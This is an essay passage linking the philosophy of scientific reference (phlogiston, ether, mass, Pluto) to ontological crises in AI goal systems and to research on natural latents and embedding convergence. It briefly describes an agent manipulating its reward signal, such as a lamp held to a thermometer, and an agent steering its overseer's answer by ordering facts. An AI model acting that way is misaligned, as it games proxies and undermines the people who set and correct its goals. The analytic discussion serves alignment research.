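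They make the same objection to Kitcher. Suppose Priestley said, "Dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air." According to Kitcher's theory, "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen, and oxygen does support combustion better. To conclude that Priestley's sentence was true, Kitcher must also assume that a sentence is true if it correctly describes whatever its terms refer to according to his theory.

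Kitcher suggested that scientists often reason in this way. By 1836 most astronomers accepted that another planet was causing irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and in the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier separately worked out where it should be. Johann Galle received a letter from Leverrier asking him to look for the planet, and he found Neptune that evening. Bishop and Stich reply that the astronomers had extremely well-confirmed theories to support both steps, but that Kitcher has no such theory connecting reference with truth.

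The objection weakens arguments for realism more than it weakens claims about what Priestley was discussing. Even if Maxwell's "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, it doesn't follow that there is an ether, because we now use the word for a mechanical medium. Chemists decided that metals contain no phlogiston by experimenting on metals, without needing a theory of reference.

### Evidence from before the new theory

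The circularity affects samples and measurements least, because they are the evidence that depends least on the later theory. A historian can find the fossil that Osborn specified, or follow Priestley's instructions for heating red calx of mercury, without knowing any later science. The historian needs the later theory only to say what the sample is made of and whether it is all of one kind.

Beliefs that speakers refused to give up are recorded in letters and books, many of them older than the successor theory. It is hard to choose among these beliefs without thinking about which ones survived. A historian could reduce this bias by listing the beliefs from the older texts alone, and only then checking which ones the new theory kept. By this standard, Bain and Norton's list of the electron's properties does better than Psillos's core description of the ether. Physicists were using the first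 items on Bain and Norton's list by 1900, while Psillos's description leaves out Maxwell's view that the ether is a material substance.

People can react to a new theory only once it exists. But they reacted to the theory as it was then, which may differ from ours, and they had used the old word themselves. Both facts make Kirwan's conversion useful evidence. It is evidence about inflammable air, which he had considered, but not about electrons, which he had never heard of. A reaction is least useful when it is a decision about how to use the word from now on, as it was with Pluto.

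### What a speaker would have said

If a speaker never learned of the new theory, we might ask what he would have said about it. McLeish doubted that this question has an answer in Priestley's case. Even if it does, the islanders' case shows that the answer may depend on the order in which the speaker learns the facts.

Jackman's example of gold and platinum has the same structure. Platinum passed the old tests for gold, such as dissolving only in a certain mixture of acids. When chemists learned to tell the two metals apart in the eighteenth century, platinum made up a tiny part of what people called gold, so it was treated as a metal that had been mistaken for gold. Large amounts of platinum from South Africa came into circulation only after the 1920s. If they had come into circulation before chemists could distinguish the metals, people might have decided there were two kinds of gold,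 as they did with jade. So there may be no single answer to what a goldsmith in 1650 would have said about platinum.

A stricter test would count the speaker's answer only if it were the same whatever order the speaker learned the facts in. Dalton would probably have kept using "atom" for his chemical units whether he first learned that they have parts, that those of one element can differ in weight, or that they can change into other elements, because he would have needed a word for the units in any case. An answer that passes this test is close to what Jackman calls a settled meaning, one that stays the same however history continues, but we can use the test without accepting that later events determine the meaning in unsettled cases.

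Whether chemists kept the word "phlogiston" might have depended on the order in which they learned the facts. Suppose a chemist in 1780 had first learned that metals lose electrons to other substances when they calcine or dissolve in acid, and that charcoal can restore the electrons. He might have said that electrons were phlogiston. If he later learned that a calx also contains oxygen, and that the electrons stay in the calx, he might have corrected his beliefs about phlogiston and kept the word. The chemists who actually gave up phlogiston learned about oxygen first. Their reactions are still evidence that the word referred to nothing, but weaker evidence than if the order had made no difference.

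## Carrying an AI system's goals into a new model of the world

When an artificial agent replaces its model of the world, its goal may assign values to states that the new model does not contain. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model. An agent that never changed its ontology would avoid the crisis, but it could not learn very much.

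In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a given temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description.

The obvious repair, replacing the atoms' movement with its quantum counterpart, works for the air in a room but not for very cold things. Suppose the region contains liquid helium, which the agent should keep at 2 kelvins. In classical physics, atoms at that temperature have an average kinetic energy of about $4\times10^{-23}$ joules. In quantum physics, the atoms of a liquid never come to rest, and those in helium at 2 kelvins have about five times that energy. If the agent kept its old definition of temperature, it would conclude that the helium was at about 10 kelvins and could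 go on cooling it forever without reaching the target. If it kept the rule that no heat flows between bodies at the same temperature, it would stop cooling at 2 kelvins.

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its goal is about coins and other everyday objects, so when a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, the goal no longer applies to anything in the model and the robot crashes. Wei Dai thinks people avoid this by not translating their goals into physics. We keep a model made up of ourselves, other people and inert matter, and consult physics only where it improves a prediction. We therefore never have to decide which patterns of particles are pains. This might stop working if people could copy or merge their minds. Someone who wanted everyone's views to count equally would have to decide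 whether a person with a thousand copies gets one vote or a thousand.

### Phlogiston, mass and planets as goals

*Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The history of science provides some harder examples.

Suppose an agent that knows the chemistry of 1780 has to keep the air in a sealed workshop low in phlogiston, and then learns modern chemistry. If it maps "phlogiston" to nothing, the air never contains any, so the agent meets its goal even if it turns off the ventilation and the workers suffocate. The simplest mapping does better if it translates whole expressions. A short rule that pairs "low in phlogiston" with "rich in oxygen" carries over the old records about candles and mice, so the agent supplies oxygen. This is roughly what the owner wanted, though too much oxygen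 is a fire risk, and carbon dioxide can harm people even when oxygen is plentiful.

Now suppose a collector has told the agent to fill a jar with phlogiston. The shortest rule that covers the reactions maps "phlogiston" to "electron", so the agent would deliver an electrically charged jar. The collector would presumably rather be told that phlogiston doesn't exist. A mapping between two theories contains no information about why someone wants something, so the agent can't use it to tell that the collector cared about the substance while the workshop owner cared about its effects.

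A commenter on Wei Dai's post argues that learning that something isn't real is far harder to deal with than learning that it isn't fundamental. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of a crisis. Wei Dai doubts that this crisis is severe, since a world without gods is just a special case of the old model, with the number of gods set to zero. That may be true of the model, but for someone whose only goal was to please God, no action would be better than any other, just as for the agent that mapped "phlogiston" to nothing.

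A goal about mass has too many translations into relativity theory, because "mass" could mean rest mass or relativistic mass. Suppose a builder tells a Newtonian agent to make the mass of a stockpile of iron as large as possible, and the agent has 1,000 tonnes when it learns relativity theory. If "mass" means relativistic mass, the agent can get 1,250 tonnes by accelerating the iron to 0.6 times the speed of light. Which mapping is simpler depends on the textbook. Giving each meaning a probability of one half does not solve the problem, because the moving iron then counts as 1,125 tonnes, and the figure still grows without limit as the iron approaches the speed of light.

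The agent could instead insist on increasing both quantities, much as Field counts a sentence about mass as true only if it is true of both. It would then have a reason to heat the iron, though not to accelerate it. Heating the stockpile by 1,000 °C adds about 7 milligrams to its rest mass without adding any iron. The builder wanted more iron atoms but did not need to say so, because in Newton's physics adding atoms was the only way to increase the mass of a pile of iron. A powerful agent may have a reason to reach speeds at which the two masses differ, which historians can safely ignore.

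Finally, suppose that in 1990 a mission planner told an agent to sterilize any spacecraft landing on a planet. The simplest mapping into today's vocabulary pairs the planner's "planet" with the definition astronomers adopted in 2006, so the agent sterilizes a probe bound for Mars but not one bound for Pluto. If astronomers had voted for the rival definition, which counted Pluto as a planet, the agent would sterilize both. The planner presumably wanted to keep microbes away from places where they might survive. One such place may be the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, which is not a planet under either definition. The planner's purpose is therefore a clear reason to sterilize a probe bound for Europa, but it may not settle whether to sterilize one bound for Pluto.

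### Acting before the question is settled

Scientists can leave open what a word refers to, as chemists have done with "acid". But an agent launching a probe next week must decide whether to sterilize it, and delaying that decision also has consequences, especially in a sealed workshop.

Designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed, for example, tries to maximise the signals it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. An agent that had to keep a thermometer at 20 °C could do so by holding a lamp to it. Even without manipulation, if the mercury in the thermometer froze and shrank, the agent would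 try to heat the room by hundreds of degrees.

Some critics object that a properly specified agent would never have an ontological crisis. If its programmers define its goal and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) in the same vocabulary, all its later beliefs will be in that vocabulary too. If that vocabulary is classical and the agent encounters quantum phenomena, it will either become more and more confused or build a model of them out of classical parts. Either way, its goal still applies. Priestley similarly kept phlogiston while accepting that metals combine with oxygen. The agent avoids a crisis this way, but its goal may no longer correspond to anything its programmers wanted.

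Wei Dai also suggests that there may be no translation of our values into physics principled enough to satisfy us, because evolution put our model of the world together haphazardly. A commenter replies that the problem instead has too many solutions, since many translations would leave the robot collecting change in its old surroundings. The cases of mass and planets support the commenter. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion from 2011, one reader calls it highly premature to look for a specific algorithm while the philosophical problems are unsolved. Another worries that the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. This second worry seems less serious, because de Blanc's formula adds the errors in both directions, so the total is the same whichever model is new.

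An agent could also describe the possible mappings to the person who set the goal and ask which one to use. It can go ahead without asking if one mapping is best by a wide margin, or if all the good mappings recommend the same action. Hu's account of concepts suggests that the answer can be short, because people with similar experience can convey a concept with a few examples instead of a list of everything it covers. Choosing among four mappings takes only 2 bits. Conveying a concept takes much longer when the listener lacks the relevant experience, as when one describes a horse to people who have never seen one.

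The builder could say at once that fast-moving iron is no use, but the planner might have to think about Pluto for the first time. An agent that chose the order in which it presented the facts could then steer the planner's answer towards whatever was easiest to do. As with past speakers, it is safest to rely on an answer that stays the same whatever order the facts come in.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

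Some recent work asks when a translation is sure to exist. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. They assume that each agent's hidden variable $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

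They prove that the first agent can be sure its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses, if and only if one can work out the first agent's variable from either part alone. They call such a variable a natural latent. If one can work out its value from either part, the parts share that information, so the second agent's variable must contain it. The converse holds because the second agent might use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its hidden variable, so the first agent's variable must be a function of each.

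Their main physical example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about those of a distant chunk. A quantum model that explains what the chunks have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form, which helps de Blanc's agent. The requirement that each part reveal the variable resembles Schurz's condition that one can test for an old theoretical expression in more than one kind of circumstance.

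The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The majority is usually the same in both batches, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

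However, a natural latent has no fixed scale. Kelvin's two temperature scales are functions of each other, so the theorem does not determine which one to use. An agent that has to keep a room at one temperature can use either, but the choice matters if the agent has to maximize the average temperature of several rooms, because the two scales may rank the same heating plans differently.

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is a bigger limitation, since people usually replace a theory because its predictions fail. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the result can fail when the predictions are only close. One agent is almost certain that a cable delivers million-bit messages unchanged. The other is almost certain that the cable's output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so about 50 bits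 of evidence would change either one's mind. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole message and the second's is empty, a difference of a million bits. A later addition to the post shows that one way of constructing the latents limits how far apart they can be, but the limit is weak when there are many variables. A reader suggests that such jumps may be reasonable, because a short report of a decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a whole system.

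Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for many concepts at once. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of a visitor's questions. Information that several answers share should go in its own notebook, so that clerks have less to fetch. For example, questions about flowing liquids and animal populations would share a notebook on differential equations. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient ways of organizing the same information have hidden variables that approximately correspond.

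The correspondence need not be one to one. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes a random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at each step. Two people can each summarise the walk by recording its height at a different set of moments. A few of one person's records together largely determine each of the other's, although no single record matches another. Eisenstat says the theory still needs examples that are less artificial.

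### Comparing trained networks

De Blanc's programmers write the first model by hand, whereas neural networks learn their models from data. A network can represent a text as an embedding, a list of numbers close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. Two networks usually represent the same text with quite different numbers.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings between networks without examples of the same text in both. They trained the translator to produce embeddings that looked typical of the second network, kept their positions relative to one another, and returned to roughly the same place when translated back. This last requirement serves the same purpose as φ⁻¹ in de Blanc's procedure. For texts like those used in training, the closest match to each translation among 8,192 embeddings from the second network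 was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the networks. With hospital records, it was correct only 1 per cent of the time for one pair of networks, though others still did very well. As with Rivat's restriction on reference, a translation that works in the tested range may not work outside it. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) extends unpaired translation to networks that handle different kinds of data.

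These results fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that networks converge on the same model of reality as they improve. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks look more alike partly by chance. Some common measures of similarity rise with the length of the embeddings even when the networks have nothing in common, and researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more pairs to choose from in deeper networks. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to break the pairing between networks, then counting only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. Most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

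*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each network into a tree, using the links with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two trees shared. More capable networks shared more links, even after the correction for chance. When the shared links also had to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and capability made less difference. An agent may need only the neighbours to find more carvings like a given sample, but it probably needs the distances too if it has to weigh a small loss of one thing against a large gain of another.

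Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even perfect agreement between networks would not settle what their inner states refer to. They use a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose dogs normally cause a certain state, but a horse seen in poor light causes it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horse causes an error, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses, in which case there is no error. Two networks could match perfectly under either interpretation.

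Landau and Keren point out that Huh and colleagues link their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that Laudan attacked. Phlogiston chemists also agreed fairly well about which reactions were alike, but "phlogiston" still referred to nothing. To find out what a state represents, Landau and Keren would look at what the rest of the system uses it for. If the state opens a gate that the owner installed for a dog, opening the gate for a horse is a mistake.
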